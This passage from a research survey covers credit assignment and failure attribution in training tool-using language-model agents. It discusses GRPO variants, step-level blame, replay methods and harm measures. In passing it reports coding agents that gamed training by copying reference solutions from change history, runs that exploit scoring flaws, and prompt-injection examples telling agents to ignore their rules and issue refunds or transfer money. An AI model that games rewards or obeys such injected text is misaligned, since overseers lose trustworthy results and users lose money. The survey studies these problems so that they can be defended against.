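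| Answer before the call | Answer after the call | Parts that get the credit or blame |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | The whole run gets credit |
| Right | Wrong | The call and everything after it get blame |
| Right | Right | Only the reasoning before the call gets credit |
| Wrong | Wrong | Only the reasoning before the call gets blame |

The last row protects a call that was worth trying on a hard question. But the test compares the call only with answering immediately, so a badly chosen crop is also protected, even if a better crop would have revealed the answer. A run in which the tool changed nothing can still be penalized, because a separate signal rewards runs in which the tool corrected a wrong answer, relative to the group's average.

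*TAPO* (Dong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reduces the penalty for a tool call in a failed run if that call closely resembles one in a successful run on the same question. At a moderate similarity threshold, more than half of the tool calls in failed runs had such a match. The method raised average accuracy on seven image-search benchmarks from 62.5 to 65.2 per cent.

A matching call in a successful run shows only that the call does not guarantee failure, not that it is harmless. In the version of the file store where backups are unusable one time in a hundred, the agent could delete the live copy in 99 runs without losing the contract. Those runs would count in favor of the same deletion in the run that lost the contract. Dong and colleagues apply their method only to tools that gather information, where this danger is smaller.

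The paper describes GRPO's penalty on useful calls as a bias, but its formula compares a call's average credit over all runs with its credit in failed runs alone. GRPO also trains on the successful runs. Suppose all four runs in a group make the same search, and two of them succeed. The search gets +1 twice and −1 twice. The total is 0, which is right for a step that doesn't distinguish successful runs from failed ones. Halving the penalty in the failed runs makes the total +1. This correction may reduce harmful noise, but it also favors calls that happen to appear in successful runs.

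### Separating the tool calls from the final answer

*SLCA-GRPO* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates each run's tool calls, and the reasoning around them, from its final message to the user. In one of the paper's examples, a customer asks whether an order can be returned for a refund to the original payment method. The agent looks up the order and the correct policy, but misreads the policy and answers yes. A single score for the run may penalize the correct lookups along with the wrong answer.

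One method scores the tool calls and the final message separately, normalizes each score within the group, and applies each score only to the tokens it covers. In the file store example, this would let a trainer penalize the deletion without discouraging the honest summary that reported it.

Zhan and colleagues present this as deliberately accepting bias to lower variance. Tool calls affect the final message, but the method ignores that effect when it updates them, on the assumption that the separate score for tool calls contains enough information. The method scored 2.5 points higher than GRPO with the same data and rewards on tasks like those in training, and 9.2 points higher on τ²-Bench, a benchmark in which agents help simulated customers with retail, airline and telecom problems.

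### Penalizing the responsible step

Even a method that finds where an error appeared may blame the wrong step. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Of Errors and Echoes*, give the example of a shopping agent whose user wants item A and requires payment by gift card:

1. The agent selects item B by mistake.
2. It checks the stock of item B, before anything reveals the mistake.
3. It keeps using item B after a tool's output has revealed the mistake.
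4. It switches to item A.
5. It pays by credit card.

A method called ECHO uses a second language model as a judge. The judge reads the whole run to find possible errors and trace their consequences. It then reassesses selected steps using only the information the agent had when it acted. Step 2 gets no separate penalty because the agent had no way to notice the error. Steps 1 and 3 share the penalty for the wrong item equally, and step 5 gets a separate penalty for breaking the payment rule. All steps also get the usual signal from the run's final score.

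The equal split resembles the earlier repair in which the members of a joint cause shared one fine. Diao and colleagues adopt it as a neutral convention, because one cannot tell from a single run how much each decision contributed. They also limit the credit for step 4 to a fraction of the penalty for step 1. Otherwise, the agent could earn net credit by making mistakes and then correcting them.

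Diao and colleagues compared ECHO with simpler training signals on τ²-Bench, using an 8-billion-parameter model. ECHO scored 9.5 points higher than training on the final score alone. The best simpler rule, penalizing only the first error in each run, came within 2.8 points of ECHO, so most of the gain did not require sharing blame or limiting credit for repairs. The first-error rule did better than ECHO on the telecom tasks, and penalizing every error did better on the airline tasks.

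When parts of the method were removed one at a time, performance fell most without the separate assessment of what the agent could see. Courts reject hindsight because it is unfair to defendants, and this result suggests that it may also make training less effective.

The results depend on the judge, and the decisive step is not always clear. *My FAULT* (2026), which describes another method that penalizes individual steps, used a language model to pick the earliest decisive step in failed runs. In a blind second labeling of 48 runs, the chosen step was within one step of the original choice in 75 per cent of cases.

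Some errors are simple enough for fixed rules to catch. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) penalizes a step if, for example, the agent runs the same command for the third time in a row or runs one that does nothing. The rules only subtract reward, so the agent cannot collect extra reward by adding steps that satisfy them.

### When the harmful step is in a successful run

Almost all of these results measure whether agents completed their tasks, not whether they did damage. A harmful call can be part of a successful run. Suppose an agent is asked to free disk space, and only one of four runs frees enough, which it does by deleting the folder that contains the contract. If the score measures only disk space, that run gets 1 and the others get 0, so every token of the deletion gets an advantage of +1.73. More precise attribution would make this worse, because it would concentrate the credit on the deletion.

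*Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that during training, coding agents searched a project's change history for the reference solution instead of solving the problem. This misconduct led to apparent success, so a trainer who scores only the final code would reinforce it.

The trainer therefore needs a separate measure of harm. *AgentBoundary* (2026) records task success and forbidden side effects separately for each run. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains robots with separate task rewards and safety costs, because a robot can make progress on its task while hitting something. *SafeDojo* predicts the risk of contact at every step but averages the riskiest steps into one cost for the run.

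In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) train agents to check a planned action for danger and refuse if necessary. A language model compares complete runs in pairs and chooses the safer and more appropriate one. Each run gets one point for each win and half a point for each tie, and GRPO converts the points into advantages.

Suppose a web page contains a malicious instruction to transfer money, and the judge always prefers the run that stopped earlier. Leaving aside separate terms for format and length, four runs would get these values:

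| What the agent does | Points | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses immediately | 3 | +1.34 |
| Opens the payment page, then stops | 2 | +0.45 |
| Enters the password, then stops | 1 | −0.45 |
| Makes the transfer | 0 | −1.34 |

A score that recorded only whether the transfer went through would treat the first three runs alike. The comparisons favor early refusal, but they give every action in a run the same value. Opening the payment page gets +0.45 here because two other runs were worse, and its credit would turn negative once most runs refused immediately.

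Training a 7-billion-parameter model with these comparisons raised its refusal rate on harmful tasks from 74 to 87 per cent and halved its harm score, from 0.18 to 0.09. When Agarwal and colleagues gave each run a single score instead of comparing pairs, the refusal rate was 79 per cent and the harm score 0.14. Removing the explicit safety check reduced refusals more, to 59 per cent. Another model, which had refused too many harmless tasks, became more useful after the training but slightly less safe.

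A penalty for the whole run can also work when the trainer can detect misconduct directly. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a fixed penalty for runs caught exploiting flaws in the scoring reduced such runs to below 20 per cent while preserving legitimate performance. Larger penalties also reduced cheating on programming tasks outside the model's training, from 38 to 15 per cent on one benchmark.

Several other methods assess safety in more detail but still train on a combined score. *RUBAS* (2026) grades complete runs on helpfulness and on the safety of the tools used, their arguments and the final response. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) scores each turn of a conversation and combines the scores into one reward. In *From Shallow to Deep* (2026), the penalty for a chat response grows with each harmful token until the model switches to a refusal.

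Two methods act on units smaller than a whole run, but neither trains an agent to make safer tool calls. *TRACE* (2026) weights individual tokens and learns from single requests and responses. *StepSafe* (2026) trains a separate monitor to decide at each step whether to let an agent continue, ask for clarification or stop it. The monitor could block a harmful deletion without changing the agent's tendency to attempt one.

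None of these safety studies tests whether a tool-using agent does less harm when the penalty falls on the harmful step alone or on the whole run. Diao and colleagues make the closest comparison, but they measure how well agents complete customer-service tasks.

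## Finding the responsible step in recorded failures of language-model agents

A trainer who wants to penalize only the harmful step first has to find it, often in a log of dozens or hundreds of steps. Researchers now use failed runs of language-model agents to test how well programs can do this. In most of these runs, the agents did no damage but failed at ordinary work, such as answering a question from the web or repairing code. Finding the step responsible for such a failure is much the same as finding the step responsible for harm.

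### The earliest step that would have changed the outcome

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical failure. A team of agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. At step 12, one agent retrieved a table with the right information. The mistake came at step 16, when another agent compared the rankings but left out *Demon Slayer*, which was tenth in the table, and used the film below it instead. As a result, the team answered five at step 19, when the correct answer was six.

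The Who&When benchmark made finding the responsible step a standard task in 2025. Given a failed run, a program must name the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed, and the agent that took it. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that keeps everything before a step, replaces the action with a feasible correct one, and lets the system continue from there. If the system now succeeds, the step is a decisive error, and the earliest decisive error is the answer. This is the but-for test with the later actions generated again. It leaves open what to conclude when a corrected run succeeds on one attempt and fails on the next.

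Who&When contains 184 failed runs. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) report in *CoLFA* that 126 of them come from agent teams assembled by an algorithm and average 8.7 steps. The other 58 come from hand-built teams and average 51.6 steps.

Experts labeled the runs in Who&When by judging the logs, not by rerunning corrected versions, as Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) note in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. A score therefore measures how often a program agrees with the experts. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, warn that such labels are often ambiguous. According to Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, the best models at first found the labeled step in only 14.2 per cent of runs.

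### Accuracy since 2025

Programs have improved a great deal on short runs and much less on long ones:

| Benchmark | Origin of the failures | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | An injected error | 80.3% (Deng and colleagues) |
| Who&When, 184 runs | The agents' own errors | 52.7% (Deng and colleagues) |
| LongRCA Bench, 1,140 runs | The agents' own errors | 23.6% (Luo and colleagues) |

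Part of the improvement comes from better models. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, prompted several recent models without any special method. GPT-5.6 Terra found the labeled step in 52 per cent of the short runs. On the long runs, it found the step in 36 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 in 39 per cent. These percentages imply a test set of 28 long runs, so the two models differ there by one run.

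How the log is presented to the model also affects accuracy. When Luo and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 whole logs to read at once, it found the right step in 3 per cent of the long Who&When runs, compared with 33 per cent when they used their own method. The method works backward from the final result, following tasks that one agent handed to another and distinctive numbers or phrases that recur. It shows the model detailed records of the steps it reaches, with a brief overview of the whole run.

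Deng and colleagues also trace how information passed from step to step. Their program marks suspicious steps, works out where each error came from and what happened to it in later steps, and then chooses among the candidates. When they removed the links showing how errors spread but kept the same candidate steps, accuracy fell from 52.7 to 40.2 per cent. The full method found the right step in only 17.2 per cent of runs with 33 to 130 steps.

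When programs pick the wrong step, they are often far from the right one. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) found many errors of more than 30 steps in the hand-built part of Who&When. On *LongRCA Bench*, where runs average 156 steps, Luo and colleagues' best predictions were within five steps of the labelled step in 36 per cent of runs, and the average miss was about 35 steps.

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues give one reason the responsible step can be hard to find, which they call downstream contamination: an error that looks harmless may have consequences that look dramatic. In one of their examples, a wrong click at step 12 takes an agent to an irrelevant web page, and its next steps are failed attempts to recover. A program that judges each step separately tends to pick one of those attempts as the error. Their method shifts part of the suspicion from each later step to the earlier steps it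 drew on. It estimates which steps those were from a language model's attention patterns. With a 9-billion-parameter model, the method found the right step in 48 per cent of short runs and 34 per cent of long ones.

Zheng and colleagues suspect that models detect more errors than they report. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of small models. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the classifier found the right step in 48 per cent of the short runs, while the model's own answers were right in at most 14 per cent. But the classifier learned from labeled runs, which the prompted model never saw, so it may partly have learned where mistakes tend to occur in this benchmark. The same kind of classifier reached 37 per cent with a model of half a billion parameters, which makes that explanation more plausible.

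### Labels from injected errors

*Who&When Pro*, released in July 2026, exactly replays the beginning of a successful run, injects an error, and lets the run continue to failure, so it does not rely on experts to label each failure. This method produced 12,326 failed runs from 26 benchmarks, including some with images or video. *AgenTracer* had already used injected errors and replays with changed actions to label training data for an 8-billion-parameter model, which beat much larger models on Who&When.

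When researchers inject an error into a successful run, they know exactly where the error entered. They can be slightly less certain that it caused the failure. The original run shows that the agent could succeed from that point, but an agent that succeeds four times out of five would sometimes have failed anyway.

The 80 per cent accuracy on these runs is also weak evidence of accuracy on natural failures. An injected error follows sound steps, whereas an agent that fails on its own may make several mistakes and later correct some of them. Runs in Who&When Pro also tend to be shorter. Deng and colleagues found a middle range of 6 to 8 steps in Who&When Pro and 11 to 32 in Who&When.

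### Reading a log and changing a run

Most of these programs only read the log, even when their instructions mention counterfactuals. At the end of Liao and colleagues' method, for example, a language model judges whether repairing each candidate step would have prevented the failure, but nobody runs the repaired version.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading the record of a failure is not enough to distinguish its cause from something that merely accompanied it. In a collection of attacks on agents they examined, 84.9 per cent of the successful attacks arrived through responses from online services. That figure is weak evidence that the route is especially dangerous, because 84.6 per cent of all the labeled tasks used it. After adjusting for the type of attack and behavior, they estimated that the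 odds of success were 1.15 times as high for this route, with an uncertainty range of 0.63 to 2.02, which is consistent with no difference.

Collections of failures have a similar limitation. If the agent skipped a check in every failed run, the omission may look like the cause, but the agent may have skipped the check just as often in successful runs. A trainer can rule out some of these explanations by comparing failed and successful runs, or can change the step and continue the run to see whether the outcome changes.

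### Causal Agent Replay

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, considers a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides on a refund, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The tool call moves the money, but it only carries out the decision made one step earlier. Shah's method looks for that decision as follows:

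1. Restore the state before a chosen step, with all earlier actions as recorded.
2. Let the same agent choose its action at that step again.
3. Let the run continue to the end, and repeat this many times.
4. Compare the rate of bad outcomes with the recorded outcome, and calculate a confidence interval for the difference.
5. After testing every step this way, select the latest one whose interval excludes zero.

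Shah calls the selected step the point of commitment. Up to that step, the run could still have succeeded if the agent had chosen again. The method can also force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history or switch to another model, but attribution relies on sampling again from the unchanged agent.

The last rule is necessary because redrawing an early step also redraws all the later ones. Take the file-store agent that purges the backups in 20 per cent of runs and independently deletes the live copy in 50 per cent. In the recorded run it did both, and the company lost the contract. With enough replays, the results would be:

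| Action redrawn | Loss rate in the replays | Effect | Drop to the next effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename photographs | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Purge backups | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Compress log files | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Delete live copy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Send summary | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Renaming the photographs has one of the largest effects, because resampling that step gives the agent another chance to leave the backups and the live copy alone. Choosing the step with the largest effect would be a mistake. Shah's rule selects one of the two causes, the deletion, but misses the other, the purge.

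The last column recovers both. Each effect is the recorded loss minus the risk of loss just before the step, so the drop from one effect to the next is the increase in risk at the first of the two steps. These drops are the temporal-difference errors from the earlier table with the signs reversed. A trainer could use them as penalties, but estimating them takes more replays because each is the difference between two noisy estimates.

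The point of commitment also depends on the number of replays. Suppose redrawing the last important step would save the run only 5 per cent of the time. With ten replays, there is a 60 per cent chance that none succeeds, and the method would then select an earlier step or none. If the agent always makes the same harmful choice, redrawing never helps, and the trainer would have to force a different action.

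### Two steps that fail together

Shah estimates Shapley values for failures that need more than one wrong step. The method keeps some of the recorded actions, redraws the others, and measures how much each recorded action adds to the rate of bad outcomes. The exact values are 0.6 for the purge and 0.3 for the deletion, the same split as in Li and colleagues' credits.

Shah tested the estimator on an artificial process with three steps, in which the outcome is bad only if the first two both go wrong. The estimates for the three steps were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0. The known total was 0.91, which corresponds to a 30 per cent chance of each step going wrong. The exact value for each of the first two steps is half of that, or 0.455. Redrawing one step at a time would give effects of 0.91 and 0.7, which add up to far more than the total.

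The test shows that the calculation works when the answer is known. Shah's validation covers only artificial processes of this kind, and the demonstrations with agents use simulated tools. Replaying a run with real tools is harder because it might send the same email twice or delete more files. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites such irreversible actions as a reason repeated trials are often impractical for agents.

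### Repairs that become training pairs

Bonagiri and colleagues replace a step with a corrected version instead of sampling it again. A language model reads the step and the feedback on the failure, then proposes three small corrections. If any of them turns the failure into a success, the step counts as responsible. The method then keeps the successful correction that changes the least text.

It repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7 per cent:

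| Task | Failed runs | Repaired | How the method decided that a repair worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 330 | 173 (52.4%) | Predicted the outcome |
| Python programming | 488 | 201 (41.2%) | Ran the program |
| Difficult web questions | 146 | 32 (21.9%) | Predicted the outcome |
| Medical research on the web | 335 | 149 (44.5%) | Predicted the outcome |

Only the programming repairs passed an actual rerun. The other 354, or 64 per cent of the total, rest on predictions of what would have happened. These predictions may well be right, especially in arithmetic, but they lack the advantage that an executed intervention would have over reading a log.

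A successful repair also doesn't prove that the original step was wrong. If a model inserts the correct answer into the last step of a calculation, the run succeeds even though the mistake came earlier. Bonagiri and colleagues limit this problem by favoring small edits, and report that most repaired runs had only one or two responsible steps. A simpler method, having the model revise its own answer, repaired 80.3 per cent of failures on the programming tasks, about twice as many as theirs, but changed more of the text.

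Each repair pairs the step the agent took with a better one for the same situation. Preference training can use these pairs to make the better step more likely. Unlike a penalty, a pair also shows the agent what to do instead. But the gains that Bonagiri and colleagues report come from repairing individual runs, without changing the model's weights. In mathematics, the repairs raised accuracy from 75.0 to 88.1 per cent, the same accuracy the model had achieved without the structured log that the method requires.

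### The earliest step and the latest step

Who&When asks for the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run. Shah looks for the latest step at which the agent could still have saved it by choosing again. In the film example, both rules could lead to the faulty comparison at step 16. In the file store they can give quite different answers:

| Recorded run | Earliest correctable step | Latest step that still matters |
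|---|---|---|
| Purge, then deletion of the live copy | Purge | Deletion |
| Contract order, then key order | None, if the other order stays | Contract order |
| Timer, then noon deletion | None, if the other action stays | Timer |
| Three missed backups | First miss | Third miss |

Correcting either of the two midnight orders leaves the other in place, and the contract is still lost. A program that corrects one step at a time therefore finds no responsible step, although a benchmark would still require it to name one. Correcting steps in pairs would identify the two orders, but a run of 100 steps has 4,950 pairs to test.

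Redrawing can identify a responsible step in this example because the agent issues each order only half the time. If it chooses again at step one, it avoids both orders in a quarter of the replays. After the contract order, choosing again at step two can't save the contract, so the contract order is the point of commitment. Shah's Shapley values would be 1/8 for each order. They are small because this agent loses the contract in three-quarters of all runs.

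Shah's rule does worse with the timer, which it selects because setting it made the loss certain. That is the wrong answer to "what destroyed this contract?", though a trainer may still want to discourage setting the timer because it added risk.

If the trainer penalizes only the first of the three missed backups, an agent that has already missed one chance does not learn to take the next one. If the trainer penalizes only the third, the agent may learn to wait until the last moment.

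According to the summary in *Failure as a Process* (2026), Zhao and colleagues annotated 1,794 coding-agent runs and divided each failure into its onset, its lock-in, and the stage at which it becomes observable. The onset resembles the earliest correctable step, and lock-in resembles the point of commitment. A trainer who records both knows when the failure began and how long the agent had to correct it.

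### Snapshots that did not replay

Every method that restarts a run depends on restoring the earlier state accurately. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with 24 saved states of a simulated environment. A fixed script chose the actions, so differences could not come from a language model. The simulated tools failed at random either 5 or 20 per cent of the time.

Each restored snapshot matched the saved state exactly, according to a digital fingerprint of its contents. But the continuation differed from the live run in 9 of 24 states at the lower failure rate and 20 of 24 at the higher one. Two unrelated sequences of tool failures would have differed about as often.

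The cause was the random-number generator. A computer draws its "random" numbers from a long sequence, and the snapshot did not record the live run's position in that sequence. The restored run therefore started from a different position and met different tool failures. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved and restored the position, all 24 states matched the live run at both failure rates.

The common check of comparing restored copies with one another would have missed the problem. Five copies restored from the same snapshot agreed in all 24 states because they all started from the same wrong position. Only a comparison with the live run, or with a run rebuilt from the beginning, revealed the difference. The final score would not have revealed it either, because the script retried failed calls and got the same score in every case. It is unknown how much such differences would affect a language-model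 agent, which might respond to a failed call by trying something else.

How accurate a replay must be depends on the question. To estimate an average effect like Shah's, the replays may have different tool failures from the original run, as long as the failures occur at the right rate and vary between replays. If every replay starts from the same wrong position, they may all share the same unusual sequence of failures, and running more of them will not average it out. A question about this particular run, as with the two disks and the power surge, requires the original random events.

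Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a reporting standard based on this distinction. Anyone who claims that an agent failed because of something in its history should restore the state, change only that part of the history, and run the same agent forward. They should also report how closely a restored run matches the live run when nothing is edited. The match must be exact for a claim about a single run, but only within a margin set in advance for a claim about averages. Researchers could instead use an estimation method they have validated on representative cases confirmed by intervention.

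Several existing methods restart runs from an intermediate point. DoVer, for example, edits a plan or message at a saved step and continues from there. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that none of the methods they reviewed reported a measured rate of agreement with the live run. Their own two experiments do not meet the full standard either. Companies that use a model through a provider's servers may be unable to replay it exactly, so they would have to rely on averages.

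Changing an agent's history without restoring the environment to match can also make a test misleading. Suppose a trainer removes the purge from the file-store agent's log but leaves the backups deleted. The agent then has no record that the backups are gone, a mismatch that would not arise in an unedited run, whether or not the agent purged them. To measure the full effect of the purge, the trainer has to restore the backups too. The state of the files can make a large difference. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which coding agents fixed 58.9 per cent of bugs when each task began with a clean copy of the project, but 36.5 per cent when they inherited the results of earlier work.

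### From a diagnosis to a better agent

To test whether their diagnoses help an agent improve, Deng and colleagues used them to revise the written instructions that the agent consults during spreadsheet tasks. On 100 new tasks, these instructions raised accuracy by 6 to 15 percentage points compared with instructions produced by the same procedure using its original diagnoses. The improvement appeared with two models and two sets of starting instructions, so it is unlikely to be chance. But the models' weights did not change, and it is unclear how much of the improvement came from naming the right step, since the instructions also drew on explanations of what went wrong.

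Oh and colleagues reverse the usual order and obtain step scores from training that has already taken place. Under a common training objective, which rewards the agent but discourages it from moving far from a reference model, they prove that the best policy satisfies

A(s, a) = β log [π(a | s) / π₀(a | s)],

where π is the trained policy, π₀ is the reference model and β sets how strongly the objective discourages change. An action that training made more likely therefore has a positive advantage. The trainer needs no replays, only the two models' probabilities for each action. On Who&When, this score came close to the accuracy of a method trained specifically to find errors.

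The formula is exact only if training has found the best policy. If the file-store agent wrongly learned in training to delete apparent duplicates, the deletion would get a high score. The method is therefore least reliable for mistakes that come from training.

Diao and colleagues' experiment with the ECHO judge is still the most direct evidence that step-level blame can improve training, but it did not measure how often the judge was right. Luo and colleagues say they have not yet tested whether their more accurate attributions lead to successful repairs. None of these studies compares the harm done by otherwise identical agents trained on more and less accurate attributions.

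The kind of mistake a program makes may matter as much as how many it makes. If it blames the wrong steps at random, the penalties fall on many different actions and may partly cancel out over many runs. Downstream contamination instead pushes the blame toward later steps, where the failure becomes visible. In the file store example, the penalty could again fall on the honest summary.
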